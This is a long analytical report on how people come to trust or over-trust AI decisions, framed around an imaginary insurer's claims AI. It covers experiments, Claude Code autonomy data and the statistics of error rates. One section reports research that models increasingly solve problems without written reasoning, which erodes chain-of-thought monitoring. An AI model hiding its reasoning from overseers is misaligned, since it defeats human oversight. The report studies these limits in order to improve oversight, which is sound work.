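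A reviewer's first few files could therefore have an outsized effect. With the AI wrong on 2% of claims, about one new reviewer in ten would see an error in their first five randomly chosen files. That reviewer might follow the AI less than a colleague who uses the same system but sees no error until the third week. Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, concludes that first experiences can make people rely on an AI too much or too little for a while. It includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for years. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which Kahr notes may not always be appropriate.

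### Many successes and no change of mind

The legal experiments also show stated trust rising without a matching change in behaviour. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate AI. Stated trust in the more accurate AI rose over the 20 cases, while reliance on it merely did not decline.

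In a longer paper that includes a replication, Kahr and others examined how trust and reliance affect each other from case to case. Earlier levels of each predicted later levels of the other. If relying on an AI makes people trust it more, a reviewer who starts accepting recommendations to clear a backlog may come to trust them without having checked whether they were right.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with an AI on correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, they chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as implied by the version of the formula that counts successes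 and failures equally.

In *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), the same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, showed that this average combined two very different responses. After feedback, 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all, while those that did change moved about 95% as far as the benchmark. The 95% figure overstates how well participants updated, because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed their estimate and didn't. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider.

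These results offer only weak support for the idea that failures count for more than successes. After the researchers adjusted for how surprising each result was, participants were somewhat more likely to change their estimate after a failure than after a success. But someone who already rates the AI at 95% has little room to go higher, which could produce the same pattern. Among the models in which beliefs changed, one that weighted successes and failures differently most often fit best. But when the researchers generated artificial data from that model, their method identified it correctly only 40% of the time. The experiment gives no reason to think that a typical failure counts six times as much as a success.

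At the end of a task, participants who never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, so they hadn't simply been right from the start. An insurer can't assume that reviewers will learn how accurate the AI is just by using it for long enough. The insurer may have to show them a running summary of results, though Biswas and colleagues suggest this only as something to test.

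### Trust that carries over to other tasks

Participants in the same experiment carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If they finished a task rating it 10 points higher, they started the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy differed between tasks. At the insurer, a reviewer who has seen the AI handle hundreds of windscreen claims well may trust it too much when they start on foreign medical bills.

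In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how well a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system, and "resolution" for how much that trust changes when the system's ability changes. A reviewer who rates their trust in the AI at eight out of ten for every task, however well it does each one, has little of either.

Muir and Moray found that when participants lost trust in one function of a pump, they also trusted its other functions less, but their distrust did not spread to separate pumps or other systems. Reviewers may well see a claims AI as a single machine, even if separate software reads the invoices, interprets the policy and estimates the repair costs. Showing reviewers the AI's record for each type of claim would give them a reason to judge it type by type.

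### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

Field data from Claude Code cover a much longer run of results than these experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.

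Anthropic measured a gradual rise in automatic approval but did not ask these users how much they trusted the agent. Anthropic suggests that the rise reflects steadily growing trust. That may be part of the explanation, but several other things could have produced it.

One explanation is that satisfied users stay. Suppose that, of 100 new users, 20 always let the agent run and 80 never do. If 18 of the 20 and 27 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who always let it run rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. This is a serious possibility because the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures, a user had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that much are probably not typical of new users. Following the same users over time would distinguish a change in behaviour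 from a change in who is left.

Anthropic acknowledges that settings could also explain some of the rise. Approval requests were on by default, so new users who wanted fewer interruptions first had to learn how to turn them off. Now that automatic checking is the default, many users let the agent run without having decided to trust it.

The agent improved too. By their 750th session, months after their first, users were often working with a newer model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that success rates on coding tasks rose from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Users who give a better agent more freedom may be responding more to its current performance than to its past record.

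The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. Better models probably don't explain all of this growth, because turn length didn't jump when Anthropic released new ones. But turn length also depends on the task and on how fast the agent works, and most turns lasted less than a minute throughout the period. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month, with the same model, would better test whether experience matters.

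### From approving to monitoring

Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent, mainly because of the rise in interruptions. On this reading, they stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise software, where a user can often test whether the result works. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Checking a decision on an insurance claim often takes as much expertise as making it.

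However, part of the rise in interruptions may come from a change in how users stop the agent. Users who approve each action can stop it by refusing a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once they let it run, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore have risen from 5% to 9% without people stopping the agent more often. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

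An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user has caught an error. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more reserved than Anthropic about the increase in interruptions, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Each prompt triggers about ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption per 110 actions.

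The field data therefore show that experienced users approve fewer individual actions, but not whether they check less overall, because they can read the finished code without interrupting anything.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product were improving over the same period, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. The employees might have had even better results if they had kept intervening as often.

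Knowledge of the subject may matter more than familiarity with the agent. In the June report, Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task at hand. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figure was 28% to 33%, after adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month and the user's occupation. Experts also got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with 5 for novices. Giving an agent more to do isn't necessarily careless, because users who delegate more are often the ones who know best what to ask for. An insurer that judged reviewers by how many months they had used the AI would not be measuring their knowledge of the subject.

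### When checking no longer seems worthwhile

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from October 2026 with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Several had chosen not to check carefully because the task mattered little or they were short of time. Repeated success also made checking seem less worthwhile. One participant had examined the AI's work at first but later stopped, explaining, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

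Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. The interviews can't show how long the extra care lasts. They also rely on 12 people's memories of moments when they said they weren't thinking much.

Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. They missed some because they ran only general checks and others because they misread evidence of the defect, so feeling careful did not reliably indicate that they had checked the right thing.

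Silent errors make the simple model of trust more worrying, because a person counts every missed error as a success. Suppose a new reviewer starts with a = b = 2, gives successes and failures equal weight, and expects to catch every error. On the insurer's figures, a check then seems worth its cost only while the chance of error is above 2.5%. After 76 recommendations in a row that look correct, the reviewer's estimate of that chance falls to 2/80, or exactly 2.5%. At 32 files a day, the reviewer reaches that point in less than two and a half days.

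Among the 1,500 claims that the sorting rule selects, 6.7% of recommendations are wrong, so careful checks are still worthwhile. A reviewer who notices every error has about a 1 in 200 chance of reviewing 76 of these claims without finding an error. For a reviewer who notices only half, the chance is about 1 in 13. The reviewer who misses more errors is therefore much more likely to conclude that checking is a waste of time. Even a fully alert reviewer can reach this conclusion, so this is a different problem from the fall in detection during a long session.

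Planted test cases would interrupt this process by showing reviewers errors they had missed. People may form a good opinion of the AI after 76 clean results, whether or not those results justify it.

### Whether usefulness explains use better than trust

A study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore challenges the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that what people do with an AI depends largely on how reliable they think it is. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices to learn why people kept using chatbots. They define agency as people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Participants often felt that AI had increased theirs, for instance by helping them write to colleagues, organise their thoughts or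 deal with a child's diagnosis.

Those who felt such gains generally didn't change their habits much after errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It kept saying the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and went on using AI. A medical student told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," and didn't become more cautious after receiving an invented figure in investment advice.

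Such behaviour can make sense when a bad answer wastes little time. Suppose a good answer saves an hour and a bad one wastes 20 minutes. The chatbot is then worth using if it is right more than a quarter of the time, so a person whose trust fell from 0.92 to 0.73 would still have reason to use it. If a bad answer wasted ten hours, the break-even point would be about 91%, and the same fall would be a reason to stop.

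This leaves a role for trust, since a person still needs some idea of how often the AI is right. It also helps reconcile the interviews with the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of whether people used its answers. In an experiment with set tasks, the AI can't help anyone change career or leave a bad relationship, so its accuracy matters more. Lee and See had already argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because people may also lack time or find a system too much effort to use.

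The interviews can't show that agency explains use better than trust does. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used chatbots every day, so their sample excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error. They also recorded how capable people felt, and caution that this feeling may not lead to lasting ability or better circumstances. Continuing to use an AI also doesn't mean accepting its answers unchecked. One participant, a lawyer, kept using chatbots for translation at work while aware that their mistakes could look very convincing.

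The insurer's reviewers must use the AI, but they decide how closely to read each file. Skimming clears the queue sooner, even after an error has lowered their opinion of the system.

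## Whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

A reviewer who skims because the last 76 recommendations looked right has seen the AI's results but not really checked them. The insurer could try to make the AI's performance intelligible, meaning that a user can see and check whether its results are correct and why. For the kitchen floor claim, the insurer could show the reviewer how earlier refusals for slow leaks turned out, the AI's confidence in this refusal, the AI's reason for it, or the invoice line that supplied the date.

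An explanation could help the reviewer accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. It could also just make the reviewer agree more often, so an experiment has to measure both effects.

### More agreement can look like better judgment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants who also saw its written reasons followed right advice more often than those who didn't (74.6% of cases compared with 69.9%), but rejected wrong advice less often (37.7% compared with 40.0%).

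The reasons raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3) because participants agreed more with an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by about half a point. The small fall in rejections could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the reasons helped people spot errors.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. The same year, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less than easier interfaces. A later meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that on average AI assistance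 improved performance and explanations added nothing further. More recent experiments have found some explanations that do better, depending on what they contain and whether the user can check them.

### Learning how earlier cases turned out

Outcome feedback comes too late to help with the case it concerns, but reviewers can learn from it where the AI tends to go wrong. In the earlier example of a model update, reviewers overrode 2% of windscreen recommendations and 30% of those on foreign medical bills. If an adjuster confirmed those overrides, reviewers who learned the result could accept most windscreen claims quickly and read the medical bills closely. They couldn't make that distinction from an overall accuracy figure.

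People don't always make good use of an AI's overall accuracy figure either. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants solved visual puzzles and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing its answer, so they often kept their own wrong answer when the AI had a better one.

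Feedback on individual cases may not be enough to change this. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, most estimates stayed the same after feedback. The experiment tracked beliefs about the AI, so it doesn't show whether feedback helps people reject wrong answers.

The insurer should show reviewers results from both appeals and the random sample of finished claims. Reviewers who heard only about appeals would learn to doubt refusals but might keep approving bad payments.

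### Confidence that varies from case to case

A confidence signal can point reviewers to the doubtful cases, but it doesn't give them the right answer. If the AI is 80% confident in its recommendation on each of 20 claims and its scores are calibrated, about four recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer still has to find out which. This is why, in an experiment by Zhang and others that Palod and colleagues cite, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

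In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten puzzles each, either without AI or with one of four kinds of AI support. The AI was right on six of the ten. Participants who saw its probability for each possible answer accepted 75.8% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. With written reasons instead, the figures were 84.2% and 16.2%. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences could be due to chance.

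The researchers then calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever the probability of its leading option was far enough ahead, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. They worked this out afterwards from the same participants' answers, so it needs a new test, but it suggests that people didn't use some of the useful information on the screen. An insurer may get more from a confidence score by using it in the sorting rule than by showing it to reviewers.

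Warnings that don't separate good answers from bad ones can make people more sceptical of everything. This is easy to mistake for success because it reduces over-reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some groups, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

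### A traffic light for physicians

The June 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues had more encouraging results. It tested a remedy for the kind of harm the team had measured in its earlier trial of 44 physicians. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI evaluated six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation on each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

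The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the treatment group's scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

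The trial combined two cues, so its results can't show which one worked. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more careful throughout, or the traffic light may have directed them to the flawed cases. A trial with two more groups, each receiving only one cue, could separate the effects.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the gain in those cases was about 15 points. But some of it may have come from physicians following sound advice more often.

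A traffic light's reliability depends on the models behind it. The researchers planted the errors, and three other models may catch such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. The insurer could test this by planting errors its own AI has made and showing the light to a random half of its reviewers.

### Why a convincing reason may say little

A reason is informative only if it would look different when the answer is wrong. Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so wrong answers may come with good arguments nearly as often as right ones do.

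Of the insurer's 1,500 selected claims, 100 have wrong recommendations. If the AI's explanations sound convincing for 90% of the right recommendations and 85% of the wrong ones, a reviewer will find 1,345 explanations convincing, and 85 of those recommendations, or 6.3%, will be wrong. That is barely below the 6.7% error rate across all 1,500 claims, though the reviewer may feel much surer.

The reviewer could check the stated facts against the documents. If the facts hold up for 95% of the right recommendations but only 20% of the wrong ones, 1.5% of the 1,350 recommendations that pass are wrong, compared with 53% of the 150 that fail.

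Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can't check them. They gave high school graduates eight problems from an engineering entrance exam that most could not solve, each with an answer from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The rates below are derived from the paper's published results.

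| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The one-sided argument and the full reasoning mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is slightly too harsh, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against clearly improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones, but with 25 people per group, the six-point gain in rejecting wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was the same, 60.4%, with the full reasoning and with the arguments for and against.

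The insurer's two-sided format would show the best case for paying a claim next to the case for refusing it. For the kitchen floor claim, this would work only if the AI noticed the March date when it looked for reasons to pay.

People can also read too much into agreement between sources. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate AI assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. These participants followed right advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%). The change came from listings where the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement didn't make the AI more accurate. Outside the experiment, agreement often indicates that advice is right. Disagreement should have prompted a closer look, but it didn't change people's decisions, which is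 more worrying.

### When checking a reason is cheaper than redoing the task

The AI's written reasons worked much better in the third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The 80 participants answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six. With only the AI's answer, people accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With the AI's written reasons, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%.

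Their accuracy was 72.5%, above the 60% they would have scored by always following the AI. People who saw explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues, reached 55.5%. Even with the AI's reasons, people left more than half of its errors uncorrected, and each group again had only 20 people.

The results for puzzles and logic questions probably differ because explanations of logic questions are easier to check. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with a short text, but to check a written description of a visual pattern, they more or less have to solve the puzzle. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the task may not explain all of the difference, but Palod and colleagues found something similar within one task. The AI's reasoning helped most when people were familiar with a problem, and the two-sided arguments helped most when they weren't.

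The insurer can use this to decide what the AI must include in a reason. A reviewer can check "The invoice dates the leak to 12 November" in two minutes by opening the invoice, but has to go back through the whole file to check "The damage is consistent with a long-term leak".

Two minutes of a handler's time cost €1.33. If every recommendation came with such a reason, and checking it caught half of the errors, the insurer would spend about €13,300 to check all 10,000 claims and lose €40,000 to the remaining 100 errors. The total of €53,300 is less than the €65,000 for the cheapest arrangement in the earlier table, in which handlers reviewed 1,500 claims in full.

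This is optimistic, because a reviewer doing nothing else would make 240 of these checks a day and would probably tire long before finishing. A reviewer who checks only the fact the AI cites will also miss a surveyor's report the AI left out. Short checks therefore suit routine claims better than large or unusual ones.

### Three explanation formats for radiologists

Doctors might benefit more from explanations than the exam participants because they have the expertise to test a reason. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups each saw GPT-4's output in one format, which was either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with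 short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

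The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly larger than chance would produce (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

The last column only partly supports that. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a single diagnosis. The 30% also comes from only the four cases GPT-4 got wrong in that format. The list seems to have done harm, perhaps because five named options look complete and discourage the reader from thinking of a sixth.

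GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which gave that group better advice to follow. The group's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, doctors' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference. The study is good evidence for asking the AI to reason step by step, since its answers may improve, but weaker evidence that reading the steps helps doctors catch mistakes.

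### Links that few people open

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large experiment in which reasons alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Reliance on wrong answers was lower when the AI cited sources, which give the reviewer somewhere to look, and when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself. An insurer would want this pattern, and it is one of the main changes since 2021.

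Few people inspect the sources an AI provides, according to earlier research cited in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. Some may judge an answer by whether its sources look respectable, and so accept a wrong answer whose sources do. Sources may also discourage other kinds of checking. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that explanations and sources can each make people less willing to ask the AI a follow-up question.

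Some people trust an AI tool's output without further checking even when the tool requires their approval. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try an AI tool for literature reviews. The tool drew on papers they had uploaded and stopped for their approval at three points. After about 15 minutes, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the summaries more. The survey recorded how participants felt about unchecked summaries, not how many they left unchecked. Several participants asked for a clearer trail from each statement to its source.

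If the insurer displays the invoice beside the recommendation, the reviewer can hardly avoid looking at it. The insurer should show the whole invoice, because a single line would show the reviewer the November date without the March one.

### Reasoning that the AI doesn't write down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might read it to learn how the AI reached a decision. Reading it for this purpose is becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

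In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimated the limit at 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

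The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models' basic ability to predict text improves, they get better at reasoning without written steps. It also found that some later training can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains.

An AI may well be able to decide a routine insurance claim without writing anything down, although fifteen minutes of work on a claim is not the same as forty minutes of competition maths. The reasoning a reviewer sees could then be an argument for a decision the AI had already reached, or could leave out something that influenced the decision. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary, so reviewers often see even less than the written reasoning.

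A stated reason is still useful because a reviewer can check the statements in it. They can check whether the pipe was leaking by 12 November, for example, regardless of how the AI produced its explanation. But a reviewer can't conclude from sensible reasoning that the AI ignored the customer's postcode, or that it will treat the next claim the same way. The insurer has to rerun the claim with a different postcode to see whether the postcode affected the result.

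### What intelligibility adds to good results

For users who can't check an explanation, a more accurate AI is usually more useful than a better-explained one. No group in the used-car experiment matched the 75% its members would have scored by always following the AI, and GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The best evidence that explanations can help beyond the AI's accuracy comes from the logic questions, where people used the AI's reasons to correct some of its mistakes and did better than the AI. That is one small experiment, but it fits the argument that people can find errors by checking an AI's reasons that they couldn't find from its accuracy rate alone.

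Each person in these experiments saw at most 20 cases, so the experiments don't show how trust develops over months of results that people can understand. There is reason to expect trust built this way to be better founded, because a reviewer who sees both dates on the invoice is less likely to mistake that error for a success.

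## How much a run of correct decisions proves

Suppose a senior adjuster at the imaginary insurer picks 300 of the AI's recommendations at random, decides each claim from the documents before looking at the AI's answer, and finds that the AI was right every time. The AI's track record, meaning the tally of its past decisions that someone has checked for correctness, is now flawless. But an AI that makes occasional mistakes can also get 300 claims right by luck, so the insurer needs to know which error rates the run makes implausible.

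### The rule of three

If the AI is wrong on a share p of claims and its errors are independent, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^300. At an error rate of 2%, that chance is 0.2%, so the run is strong evidence that the AI's error rate is lower than 2%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%, so the run is only weak evidence against that rate.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Solving

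(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

gives p = 0.99%, the 95% upper limit on the error rate. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is close to 0.05, so the limit after n flawless decisions is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a mistake. At fifteen minutes each, checking them costs €30,000, ten times as much as showing that the rate is below 1%. The reviewer who lost interest after 76 clean files had ruled out only error rates above about 4%. The rate could still have been above 2.5%, the point at which a check by a perfect reviewer pays for itself.

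One error in 300 decisions raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%. The adjuster then has to reach 473 decisions in total, without a second error, to bring it back down to 1%.

### Predicting the next thousand decisions

A Bayesian calculation gives the chance that the AI will get the next 1,000 claims right, which the upper limit doesn't. The calculation needs a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the results came in. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

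If the AI's accuracy is a, the chance of n correct decisions is a^n. Averaged over all values of a from 0 to 1, this is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m correct decisions is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m decisions are all correct, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

| Decisions still to come, after 300 flawless ones | Chance that all are correct |
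|---|---|
| 1 | 301/302, or 99.7% |
| 300 | 301/601, or 50% |
| 1,000 | 301/1,301, or 23% |
| 10,000 | 301/10,301, or 3% |

The insurer can therefore be very confident that the AI will decide the next claim correctly and still expect errors within the month. This needn't stop it from using the AI, because the same calculation gives an expected total of only about three errors in the next 1,000 claims.

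An insurer that knows something about the AI beforehand can use a different prior. If it starts as though it had already seen about 700 other correct decisions, the 23% becomes 50%. More than two thirds of the correct decisions behind the 50% would then be assumed, so the insurer should ask the supplier what justifies them.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Both calculations assume that the adjuster catches every error. If reviewers catch a share d, the run only limits the rate of errors they notice, which is pd. The limit on the true error rate is then about

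3 / (nd).

If reviewers catch half of the errors, 300 decisions without a noticed error support an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit would be about 7%.

The insurer has only a rough estimate of d from its planted test cases. Using 67%, the lower end of the earlier 95% interval, gives a limit of 1.5%. The figure for the run has a 5% chance of being wrong and the detection rate has a 2.5% chance, so the combined confidence is at least 92.5% instead of 95%.

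The record should also distinguish wrong refusals from wrong payments. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies monitors that decide whether to intervene in a self-driving car. It shows that a log that counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. It also calls for the right answer to be determined by a rule that is fixed in advance and independent of the system's own score. The adjuster who decides each claim before seeing the AI's answer comes close to meeting this requirement.

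### Decisions that nobody checked

Reviewers mostly see the claims that the sorting rule sends them. If they find no errors among the claims on which the AI was least confident, they can only conclude that it does even better on the rest if lower confidence really means a higher chance of error. The AI was 97% confident about the kitchen floor claim, so a rule that sent reviewers only the claims below 95% would have let that mistake through, along with any others that had the same cause.

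The remedy is to check a random sample of the claims that the AI settles alone. In the example, the AI gets 100 of those 8,500 claims wrong each month. A random sample of 300 would contain three or four of these errors on average, and would contain none only about 3% of the time. Checking 300 claims costs €3,000.

The insurer can check some groups more heavily as long as software draws the claims at random with known probabilities. Suppose it checks one refusal in ten and one payment in a hundred, and finds four wrong refusals and two wrong payments. Each wrong refusal counts as 10 errors and each wrong payment as 100, so the estimated total is 4 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 240 errors. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that error limits can remain valid even when the chance of a human audit depends on the AI's score and on all earlier results. But if a group has no chance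 of selection, the sample contains no information about it.

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) apply the same principle to choosing an automation rule. In their system, one AI answers questions about financial reports and a second scores the answers. Answers that score above a threshold go out without human review, and the first AI can revise those that fall short. For each candidate rule, experts judge a sample of only the answers it would release. This matters because a stricter threshold always releases fewer answers but doesn't always lower the error rate among them.

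When an insurer tests many rules, a bad one may pass by luck. To show that a single rule's error rate is below 5%, the insurer needs 59 correct answers in a row. If it tests 20 rules and wants at most a 5% chance of approving any bad one, each rule needs 117 in a row under a simple correction. Cho and Sun use a somewhat more efficient correction.

As the experts judged more answers, the average share that the system could release rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, while the error rate among released answers stayed near 1.2%. The share rose because the experts had gathered enough evidence to show that more of the AI's answers met the standard, not because the AI had improved. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores from the second AI either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

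### When past results stop applying

These calculations apply to future claims only if the AI and the kinds of claims it handles stay the same. Cho and Sun explicitly assume that both AI components remain fixed. In the earlier example of a model update, even a long record from the old version would not have shown that overrides on foreign medical bills would jump.

The insurer can still give the old results some weight if it has good reason to believe that the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, a cautious assessor has 84% confidence in the vehicle. Counting another 1,000 from the old setting raises that to about 90%. Confidence then levels off, because more driving in the old setting can't show whether the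 new one is different.

Changes in the claims can be harder to notice. If a storm doubles the number of roof claims, software can detect the new mix. But if a court rules that the policy covers hidden rot, the right answers change while the claims look the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested both kinds of change on about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring that didn't use known outcomes detected every change in the mix but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

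A run of correct decisions is less informative when errors tend to occur together. If claims arrive in batches of ten that share a document format, and the AI gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong, 300 consecutive claims are equivalent to 30 independent tests. The upper limit on the error rate is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Sampling claims at random from the whole month avoids most of this problem for that month's claims, but next month's claims may include a new format.

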